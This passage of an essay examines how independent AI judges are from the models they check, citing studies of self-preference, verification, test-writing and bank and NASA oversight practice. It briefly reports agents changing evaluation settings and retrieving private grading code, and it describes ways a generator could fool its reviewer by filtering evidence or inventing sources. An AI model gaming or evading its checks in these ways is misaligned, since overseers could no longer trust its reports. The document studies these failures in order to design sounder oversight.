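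Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) named the resulting bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess across the two judges, each measured on its own student.

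For students built on Qwen-2.5-14B, the score was 27.9% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 21.9% between Llama and Gemini, and only 1.7% between GPT-4o and Llama. The other student model showed the same pattern. Training a generator on a judge's outputs therefore often creates a bias, but not always. The bias also grew with the share of the judge's outputs in the training data.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that produced a generator's training data. The two can be the same model, they can belong to the same family, or one can inherit from the other, by further training of its weights or training on its outputs. Product names can hide these links, because a software company can send its customers' requests to another company's model, or train a model with public weights a little further and sell it under a new name. Developers also seldom disclose their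 training data, so even a buyer who knows the exact model may not know which other models' outputs it was trained on.

Models that researchers place in different families can also share a lineage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) counts a base model, which has had only its initial training, as belonging to a different family from the finished model built on it. A base Llama 3 model that judges a finished Llama 3 model is therefore "cross-family" in the study. For an audit, the useful question is which weights and training data the two models share. A vendor who can't answer it hasn't shown that its reviewer is a different model in the relevant sense.

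### Do models prefer their own answers because they are better?

Critics of this research point out that a strong model should often prefer its own answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the eight judges together ranked Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but its bias was below average on the measure that compares ranks for the same answer.

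Differences in answer quality can also make a judge look more or less biased than it is. Awuni and colleagues first measured how much more a judge supports its own family than the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked unbiased. But Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same answers, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

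Comparing judges corrects for the quality of the answers, but it can't show which judge is right. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their physicians' review, so when a model ranks its own answer two places above the panel's ranking, the higher rank might reflect a merit the others missed. Settling that requires ground truth, meaning answers known to be right or wrong.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, looking at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The first figure is reassuring if the goal is to rank models,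 but the second matters more if the goal is to catch errors, and it tended to be higher for stronger models. Judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict chose their own wrong answers less often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that even the 86% may not show self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's support fell. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better answer, but only 6.5 percentage points of that were specific to its own answers. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

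This is a strong objection to much of the earlier work, but VeriMap largely addresses it because its analysis already makes the same comparison and accounts for questions that are hard for a particular judge.

Neither study shows that a model favours an answer because the answer is its own. A model's own wrong answer is, almost by definition, the wrong answer it rates most plausible, so it would probably accept the same answer from any source. The summary with the wrong payment term passes review whether the reviewer favours its own style or shares the extractor's misunderstanding, so the cause makes little difference to an auditor except in choosing a remedy. Rewriting the answer in another style might reduce a preference for familiar wording, but it would not correct the shared misunderstanding.

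### How much a different model helps

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct support for using a different model as the judge. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. By this measure, the contract reviewer, which raised the share of correct summaries from 90% to 92%, had a gain of 2 points.

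Models gained least from judging their own answers, more from judging answers by other models in the same family, and most from judging answers by models of other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. Further training in reasoning made models better at judging other families' answers but worse at judging their own. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so another check by the same model had little left to add.

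The comparison probably makes the different-model view look somewhat stronger than it is. When a strong model judges its own answers, most are already correct and leave little room for improvement, whereas many of the answers it judges from other model families come from weaker models and have more errors to catch. This difference is less likely to explain the link between similarity and false acceptance, because false acceptance is measured only on wrong answers.

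Models from different vendors also make many of the same errors, so switching vendors doesn't rid the judge of the generator's mistakes. Switching models usually changes the judge's ability as well as its independence, so an improvement after the switch could come from either.

### A repair that keeps the same model

The paper with the best evidence for this view also contains the strongest reply to it. Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck, a procedure that reduces false acceptances without a second model. It re-examines only the answers that the judge has already accepted. Suppose the question is where a forearm is broken, and the judge has accepted "near the wrist". The model first answers the question again without seeing that answer, and this time its output is "near the elbow". Three steps follow, each in a fresh context.

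1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "At which end of the forearm does the outline of the bone break?"
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the procedure then fixes that observation so that later steps can't change it.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one is under review, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If it chooses "near the wrist", the acceptance stands. Otherwise, the procedure withdraws it.

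The second answer only identifies what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. This is useful because a second attempt by the same model is so often wrong.

MirageCheck accepted about 45% of wrong answers, compared with about 59% for the strongest competing method. The difference is 14.6 percentage points, though another table in the paper implies about 19. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.3% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. MirageCheck needs about nine calls to the model per answer, but the extra calls don't explain the gain. In a test on two of the datasets, a majority vote of nine ordinary reviews by the same model accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck.

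MirageCheck also increases false rejections. On one dataset, it lowered the false acceptance rate from 72% under ordinary review to 40%, but raised the false rejection rate from 15% to 31%. In the five-turn feedback loop, it stopped accuracy from falling but didn't raise it, leaving it at 41.3%.

So a developer can make a same-model judge considerably better by changing what it looks at, which weakens the claim that the judge must be a different model. It doesn't show that sharing a model is harmless, because the competing methods also used the same model, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a different model would have done better still. MedGemma, which had the strongest own-error dependence, also benefited least. MirageCheck improved MedGemma's false acceptance rate by less than one point over the strongest competing method, and on every dataset, at least 80% of MedGemma's initially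 wrong answers were still approved at some point in the feedback loop.

The repair worked by making the verdict depend on a specific observation of the image instead of the model's overall impression of the answer. But the same model makes that observation, so if it can't see the break in the bone, none of the three steps will reveal it, though a radiologist's report or a measurement by another instrument might.

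## The view that the verdict must rest on evidence from outside the model

Suppose the extractor's summary gives a payment deadline of 60 days and a second model approves it. The approval is another estimate of what the contract contains, from a model trained to read contracts in much the same way as the first. A program that opens the contract and finds "30 days" in the payment clause adds new evidence, because its result depends on the contract itself. It can contradict the summary even if both models assign a high probability to 60 days.

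People who hold this view think a check is independent when something the generator didn't supply can change the verdict. Running the code, querying a database and comparing a quotation with its source can all provide such evidence. If the evidence is good, it matters much less whether the judge has a fresh context or a different model, since a compiler rejects broken code whichever model wrote it. An auditor can also repeat such a check and should get the same result. MirageCheck only partly meets this standard, since its observations come from the same model.

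### Reconsidering an answer without new evidence

Early support for this view came from experiments in which a model reviewed its own answer with no new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

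When the researchers instead used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same questions. The key kept the model from changing correct answers, which it often did without the key.

Those models are long out of date, but some later work supports the same conclusion. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and concluded that self-correction works well in tasks with reliable external feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly et al., 2025) found that performance on reasoning and planning tasks collapsed when models criticised themselves and improved significantly with a sound external verifier. Simply asking the model to try again after the verifier rejected an answer kept most of the gain, so the verdict seems to have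 mattered more than detailed feedback.

However, models can sometimes correct themselves without help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task, including logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On those puzzles, a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On two sets of harder general questions, it turned right answers into wrong ones in up to 13.25% of cases. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check its solution, so a model needs no outside evidence there. The contract reviewer can likewise see from the summary alone that an early-payment discount expires after the final deadline, but it needs the contract to find out whether the deadline is right.

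*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models and also found mixed results. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Even when a second pass greatly improves overall accuracy, it can make correct answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on maths while overturning 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right.

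Whether revision helps depends partly on how good the first answers were. If $\theta$ is the share of first answers that are correct, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-\theta)c - \theta h.$$

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its reading comprehension answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and made 5.4% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, an extractor that got 900 of 1,000 summaries right would correct 35 of the wrong ones and make about 49 of the right ones wrong. Revision would help only if fewer than about 87% of the extractor's first answers were right. So as generators improve, revising without new evidence can easily become harmful.

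### What each kind of check proves

Outside evidence varies a great deal in what it proves. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) advises teams to write down what each of their checks actually proves and what result it produces. For generated code, its list runs from compiling the program to running it beside the old system on live traffic. A similar list for the contract system might look like this:

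| Check | What a pass shows | What can pass and still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The summary has a deadline field containing a whole number of days | "60" when the contract allows 30 |
| Source match | The quoted words appear in the contract | "30 days" from the payment clause, when an amendment changed it to 45 |
| Execution | The payment software gives the expected dates for the tested invoices | A misreading that no tested invoice reveals |
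| Formal proof | The software never pays after the recorded deadline, for any possible invoice | The recorded deadline itself |
| Measurement of the real result | Payments arrived and no supplier charged a late fee | A deadline recorded as 15 days instead of 30, so that the company pays too early |
| Model opinion | A model found the summary acceptable | Any of the above |

In the execution row, whether a test exposes a mistake depends on the case chosen. Suppose the contract requires payment "30 days end of month" but the software counts 30 days from the invoice date. An invoice dated 31 March is due on 30 April under either rule, so the test passes. For an invoice dated 10 March, the software gives 9 April instead of 30 April, so the test exposes the mistake.

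Whether proof should rank above measurement is debatable. A proof covers every possible invoice but only the property someone stated, while measurement shows what actually happened, including problems nobody thought of, but only for payments the company has already made. Model opinion ranks last because a model's approval doesn't establish any definite fact, although asking a model may be the only automated way to assess whether the summary describes the dispute clause fairly.

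### Tests written by the generator

Running a test gives outside evidence about what the code does, but whoever writes the test decides what the code should do. If the model that wrote the payment software also writes its tests, it may make the same mistake in both, such as using 9 April for the invoice of 10 March, and the test will then pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this kind of test catches a fault. They had five models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept only the faulty programs that failed no more than half of the reference tests. In one workflow, the model wrote tests in the same conversation where it had written the faulty program. In the other, it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty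 program and passed on a correct one.

The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, while those written from the description detected 25%. All five models did worse after seeing the code, and asking them to reason step by step or verify their own tests didn't remove the disadvantage. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was between about 95% and 99% in both workflows, so a developer who saw only the coverage report couldn't tell that one set of tests was much weaker.

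The separation helped, but the better tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. That is partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to detect, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary code. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports low detection, with model-written tests catching at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

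Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models either the buggy or the repaired version of code from Java projects with real bugs. They asked the models for tests and ran the tests on both versions. When the models saw the repaired code, 0.46% of the tests required the buggy behaviour and 8.51% exposed the bug. When they saw the buggy code, the figures were 3.84% and 2.98%. Reasoning models wrote more tests that required the buggy behaviour, perhaps because they followed the faulty code more closely.

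Developers don't have the repaired version when they are looking for a bug, so Zhao and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need it. A model described what the code was meant to do, then wrote tests from the description without seeing the code. The share of tests that exposed the bug rose to 4.50%. Adding the description while leaving the code in place raised it only to 3.17%, and removing the code without adding a description lowered it to 2.52%. The improvement therefore came from replacing the code with the description. The same problem affects formal specifications, the precise statements of required behaviour that proofs rely on. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), when a model's specification let an incorrect program pass, it was usually because the program had misled the model, and less often because the specification was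 merely too weak.

An auditor should ask who wrote the tests and what they had read before writing them. A person or model working from the contract and the company's payment policy can set expected results that the generator didn't choose. Whether the generator can edit those tests later is a separate question of control.

### Evidence that passes through the generator

The generator can also influence a check by choosing which documents the reviewer sees. If the extractor sends the payment clause but leaves out an amendment on the last page that changes the payment date, a program will correctly confirm that the summary matches the clause, but the company will still pay on the wrong date. The reviewer, or ordinary software, should fetch the complete contract from the company's records by its reference number.

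A third risk is that the generator reports a tool's result in its own words. The extractor may open the contract, misread it and pass on the note "Contract checked: 60 days confirmed". A reviewer that receives only this note has no more evidence than before the tool call. The surrounding software can avoid this by sending the tool's original output directly to the judge, and an auditor can check the trace to see which version the judge received.

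Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record for such checks. For a quotation, the record would contain the source's address, the exact words and a digital fingerprint of the source, so that anyone could repeat the comparison later and notice if the source had changed. But if an agent invents a document at an address it controls, its quotation will match. The proposal makes such fraud observable but doesn't prevent it.

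The same weakness can appear in an ordinary database. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a credit agent that must not set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A simple database query can check the field, but the agent fills it in itself, so the query only shows what the agent recorded. Better evidence would be a signed form or a recording that the agent can't alter.

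### Why a proof depends on the right statement

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The developer writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks the proof. This check covers only what the specification requires, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The developer specifies that the output must be in increasing order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The paper's collection of test cases includes 182 in the verification language Dafny where the formal statement and the plain-English requirement disagree, and the verifier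 accepts all of them. These cases were chosen because they would pass, so the result isn't an estimate of how often such mistakes occur.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined programs from an existing code-generation method, which they reproduced with Claude Opus 4.7. On one standard set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little beyond basic properties, such as whether the program would finish. The original method didn't ask for such statements. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined specification, though a program can lack that link and still have a useful specification. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires the link, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the set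 of tasks.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people had translated into a formal language and reviewed. An audit by AI models then found translation mistakes in 11 of them. FormalConjectures, a larger public library, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to mistranslated ones. Users of the proof language Lean have discussed a case in which an AI tool proved a misstated intermediate result. The proof was so easy that a person might have become suspicious. The mistake would probably have surfaced once someone tried to use the result in the larger proof.

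One safeguard is to finalize the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. For a benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI took most of its formal statements from an existing library and had a mathematician review each one that Epoch's software had translated. A separate program then checks every submitted proof against the final statement.

Amster and colleagues automate part of the review. One model translates the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. In the sorting example, the translation would mention increasing order but not the missing items. On the Dafny cases, this procedure reached a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for a single model call with the same list of things to look for. In tests of a slightly different version with other judges, the advantage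 nearly disappeared for the strongest judge.

The final comparison still relies on a model's judgment, but it concerns two short English texts instead of a whole program. The 11 mistakes in the theorem statements also show that a model's judgment can be valuable when it points to something a person can confirm. People who require outside evidence could still use model judges to find problems that a person or a program then checks.

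### Can models tell which rules a program can check?

If programs should check every rule they can, someone has to decide which rules those are. A program can easily check a rule that records must last 24 months, but a rule that a disclosure must be "adequate" needs judgment. When an agent applies thousands of rules, developers may be tempted to let a model sort them.

Rhodes tested this with several sets of rules, including 73 from a deployed credit agent, of which 24 needed judgment. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) labelled each rule separately. All four tended to overestimate what a program could check, wrongly labelling between 29% (Claude Opus) and 71% (GPT-4o) of the 24 judgment rules as checkable.

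Agreement between the models didn't solve the problem. All four called 41 of the 73 rules checkable, but seven of those needed judgment. The unanimous labels were therefore right 83% of the time, while calling every rule checkable would have been right 67% of the time. On text from laws and financial guidance, where the models tended to err in different directions, unanimous labels were right 97% of the time.

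When a model sends a rule to a program that can't assess it, the mistake is hard to notice because the program may still report a pass. The opposite mistake, sending an easy rule to a judge, mostly wastes the company's money.

The sample has only 24 judgment rules, so the confidence intervals for the error rates are about 35 percentage points wide. The labels are also uncertain, because the original developers had graded 20 of those 24 rules with both a program and a judge. Counting these as checkable would leave only four judgment rules. The main models are fairly old, though a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, with an error rate of 92%. The results are decent evidence that models overestimate what programs can check in this kind of system, but weak evidence of how often they do so.

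Rhodes also tested the checks themselves. A model wrote a check for each rule, and the procedure accepted the rule only if its check used fields the agent couldn't write to, responded to changes in those fields and gave consistent results after neutral rewording. It accepted 20 rules, but three of them still needed judgment. That 85% accuracy was barely better than the accuracy of unanimous labels, which covered about twice as many rules. For now, a person who knows the rules should probably do the sorting.

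### Qualities that no program can check

The most serious objection to this view is that many important qualities have no deterministic check. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, the programmer nikomatsakis (2026) gives the example of a requirement to display a warning "in a prominent fashion". A program can measure the size of the letters, but prominence also depends on the rest of the page. In the contract system, the clarity of the summary and the fairness of its account of the dispute clause are similarly hard to check. A company that accepts only deterministic checks may carefully verify the number of days and overlook a misleading paragraph below it.

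If the company uses a model to judge fairness, it needs to know how good that judge is. It could ask a stronger model to grade the verdicts, but then it would need to know how good the stronger model is, and so on. Agreement between judges doesn't end this regress. When Rhodes compared model-written checks with a reference judge on rules from the EU's AI Act, checks that had agreed with the judge on one set of cases also tended to agree with it on new ones. But higher agreement didn't reliably mean that a program could check the rule. It mostly showed that the check could reproduce the judge's opinions, including any mistakes.

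Even a set of supposedly correct answers may not establish whether a model's verdicts are right. In a small trial with 100 programming problems, Kadaboina found that the false-positive rate of one panel of model reviewers differed by about 40 percentage points between two sets of problems. The quality of the reference solutions may explain much of the difference, though the prompts may also have suited one set better. A company that used only one set could have judged the same reviewers very differently depending on which set it chose.

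Defenders of outside evidence can reply that the regress has to stop somewhere for every kind of check, and that some stopping points are better than others. Someone has to check a fixed test too, but they only need to read it carefully once, because the test applies the same rule each time. To check a model judge, the company can have lawyers label a sample of summaries and use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates. The lawyers will also make mistakes, but they can cite the clause that supports each label so that a colleague can look it up. Some qualities also have measurable results. To test clarity, the company could give the summary to accounts staff and see whether they enter the right payment date.

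Another reply is to split the judgment into facts a program can check and an opinion that remains. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates to check the deadline, while a person or model decides whether the conflict is material. Kadaboina makes a similar distinction for loans. A program can confirm that the income in the decision matches the applicant's records and that a quoted policy exists, but not that the decision was fair.

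For the dispute clause, a program could check that every deadline and quotation in the summary appears in the contract. The judge would then only have to decide whether the summary leaves out something important or makes one side's position sound stronger than it is. Microsoft's article suggests narrowing the task for human reviewers too. When its author asked a customer's experts about a 2,500-word AI description of an old program, the answer was "Looks good to me on first glance". The author recommends asking experts to confirm or correct each business rule in the description separately.

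Splitting a question into smaller checks can leave out part of it. One of the rules in Rhodes's study imposed three obligations, and the program written for it checked only one. Someone therefore has to compare the smaller checks with the whole rule, which again requires judgment.

The method nikomatsakis proposes lets people or other agents later review the remaining opinion and the reasons for it. An agent writes an evidence file for each requirement, containing its reasons and the material it relied on. A program confirms that the file exists and that the listed material is accurate, and the check fails if the material later changes. For certain requirements, the program also requires the file to include particular functions or tests, so the agent can't choose all of its own evidence. A similar rule in the contract system could require the file to include every amendment, but it would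 do little good if the extractor could change the rule.

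## The view that independence depends on who controls the check

Suppose a vendor runs the contract system and earns a fee for every summary its reviewer approves. The reviewer works in a fresh context, runs on another company's model and opens each contract itself. In the first month it rejects 160 of 1,000 summaries. The vendor finds that 90 of the rejected summaries were correct and decides that the reviewer is too strict. It could drop the rule about amendments, take the hardest contracts out of the test set, send the reviewer only the pages that mention payment, or turn rejections into warnings that don't block a summary. Nearly every summary would then pass, even though the system's diagram would still show an independent reviewer.

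People who think independence depends on control would say this reviewer was never independent. The vendor gains from approvals, and it can choose the reviewer's criteria, edit its tests, filter its inputs or ignore its verdicts. Any one of those powers is enough to make the check worthless. A fresh context, a different model and outside evidence offer protection, but whoever controls those settings can remove it.

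The vendor doesn't have to be dishonest for this to go wrong. Compare the strict reviewer, which accepts 30% of wrong summaries and rejects 10% of correct ones, with the lenient one from the first example, which accepts 75% and rejects 4%. If 100 of the 1,000 summaries are wrong, the results look like this:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries approved | 840 | 939 |
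| Wrong summaries approved | 30 | 75 |
| Summaries rejected, which a person must re-check | 160 | 61 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 88.9% |

The vendor earns 99 more fees with the lenient reviewer and can truthfully point to its higher accuracy. With the strict reviewer, the company that pays the suppliers would have to re-check 99 more summaries but would base payments on 45 fewer wrong ones. It should prefer the strict reviewer if a wrong summary costs it more than about 2.2 re-checks (99 / 45), which seems likely when the result is a late fee and an annoyed supplier. Both choices are reasonable given each party's costs, so it matters a great deal who chooses the reviewer.

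The generator also has this kind of control if it has permission to change something the judge relies on. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Developers sometimes deliberately give a generator more limited control, as when Anthropic's generator negotiated its criteria with the evaluator.

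### How accountants and engineers separate the checker from the work

Accountants dealt with this problem long before AI through separation of duties, the rule that no one person should control every step of a transaction. In an accounts department, one employee might add new suppliers, another approve invoices and a third release payments. Someone who could do all three could invent a supplier and pay it. With the steps divided, fraud takes at least two people, and each person has a chance to notice the others' mistakes.

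An agent's permissions are equivalent to a person's duties. If the extractor and the reviewer share an account that can edit both the payment records and the reviewer's rules, that account controls every step, even if the system diagram shows them as separate agents.

Auditors call a related danger a self-review threat. An accountant who helped prepare a company's figures and then audits them is judging their own work, and may not question it properly. Handing the audit to a colleague in the same firm doesn't remove the threat. A consulting firm that builds the contract system and later certifies its reviewer also faces a self-review threat, even if the reviewer works in a fresh context.

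Engineers who build critical software have the most detailed account of what a separate checker needs. They call the outside check independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification asks whether the software meets its specification, and validation asks whether the specification meets the customer's needs. According to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, outsiders are needed because a development team can't be completely objective about its own work, and adding more people to the team doesn't help. NASA's *IV&V Overview* attributes the usual three-part definition of independence to IEEE, the engineering association whose standard 1012 covers verification and validation.

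Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) adds that they should have their own tools, or run extra tests on any tools they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the software. The conversion software that turned "30 days" into "80 days" in a scanned contract is a shared tool of this kind.

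Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to examine, how and when. NASA's standard also requires that they be able to send their findings to the programme's managers without the developers' approval. The National Research Council would have them report to the developers and the managers at the same time, so the developers cannot soften the findings first.

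Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the money for checking. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director and not to the space shuttle programme, so the Council considered it managerially independent. But the shuttle programme provided some of the money for its checking, so it wasn't financially independent. The contract reviewer could be in the same position if the company's risk department wrote its rules but the product team paid for its model calls. The product team could then save money by having the reviewer read only one summary in ten.

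Each of these ideas becomes a question about an agent system.

| Idea | What it requires | Question about an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | No one person controls every step | Can the generator, or any account it uses, change the judge's rules, tests or recorded verdicts? |
| Self-review threat | Nobody assesses their own earlier work | Did the people who vouch for the judge also build it, or build the generator? |
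| Technical independence | Checkers form their own view, with separate or separately tested tools | Who selects and converts the material that the judge reads? |
| Managerial independence | Checkers choose what to examine and report without the developers' approval | Who decides which outputs the judge sees, and who outside the team sees a rejection? |
| Financial independence | Someone other than the developers controls the budget | Who pays for the judge's calls, and does anyone earn more when it approves? |

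The National Research Council describes four common arrangements with different degrees of this separation. In the classical one, an outside team reports to a part of the customer's organisation that isn't involved in development. The US Navy did this for its Trident submarines, with one laboratory writing the software and another checking it. In the modified form, developers and checkers work for different companies but report to the same manager. In the internal form, they work for one company under different managers. In the embedded form, the checkers sit beside the developers, use the same checklists and report to the same manager.

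The Council writes that the embedded form "can only barely be thought of as independent", because any independence it has comes from the checkers' own diligence. An AI system is embedded at best when one developer builds both the generator and the judge, writes the instructions for both and reads the logs of both. By this standard, many of the "independent reviewers" in today's agent systems would barely count as independent.

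NASA's contracts sometimes let a supplier hire the outside firm that verifies the supplier's software. That firm then works for the supplier, which makes it harder for NASA to learn what the firm found. NASA therefore uses a small surveillance team that reads the verification plan, attends meetings between the supplier and the checker, and makes sure the findings reach the right people. The team usually doesn't repeat the technical work. A company whose vendor supplies both the extractor and the reviewer is in the same position. It could ask to receive every rejection directly, though it would need contract terms that give it access.

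### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. US regulators have published guidance on checking such models since at least 2000. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011.

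The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the joint text, keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Without that standing, even a knowledgeable and impartial critic doesn't provide effective challenge.

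The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was more specific about how to achieve this.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing and influence |
| Who should validate a model | Generally people who neither develop nor use it and have no stake in the result | No such default; the quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
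| Authority | Validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher | Standing and influence to bring about change |
| Incentives | Pay and performance reviews can reward critical, unbiased validation | Banks benefit from clear roles that account for conflicts of interest |
| Vendor models | Banks should require evidence of the design, test results and a statement of limitations | The same principles apply, though the vendor may withhold code, data or methods |
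| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), concludes that the agencies now put less emphasis on the independence of validation. That seems right, but the change is smaller than it looks. The 2011 guidance already described independence as "not an end in itself" and told banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. It let developers do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and did additional validation itself. The new guidance drops the default that validators should have no stake in the result. People who care about control would regret that, since an outsider can confirm who reports to whom much more easily than how rigorous a review was.

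The 2026 guidance still calls for validation of vendor models, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders. It says banks should understand how the product works and what data went into it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The 2011 guidance also suggested that when a vendor won't show its code, the bank can change the inputs slightly to see how the outputs respond, or compare the outputs with those of another model. The bank should also check the vendor's model against its own results.

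However, the 2026 guidance doesn't cover the systems discussed here. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to decide how to control them through their ordinary risk management. The definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank ran the contract system, the guidance would exclude the extractor and the model reviewer as generative AI, and the program that compares figures as rule-based software. A vendor's claim that its AI reviewer complies with this guidance therefore gives the bank little information.

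The guidance isn't binding either, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it won't face criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

Regulators have since addressed AI more directly. When the agencies issued the new guidance, they also planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). By June, examiners had started asking banks about AI during routine examinations, as PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters. On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence.

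The OCC's (2026) framework focuses on generative and agentic systems. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, with more independent validation for the riskiest uses. What the system can do and how closely people oversee it matter more than its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, the contract reviewer should be more independent if the accounts department pays automatically from approved summaries than if a clerk reads each one first.

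Internal audit and independent challenge are one of the framework's sixteen components. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and the degree of independence can vary with the use. So neither 2026 text gives banks a binding rule on who may control an AI judge.

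### When nobody acts on the evidence

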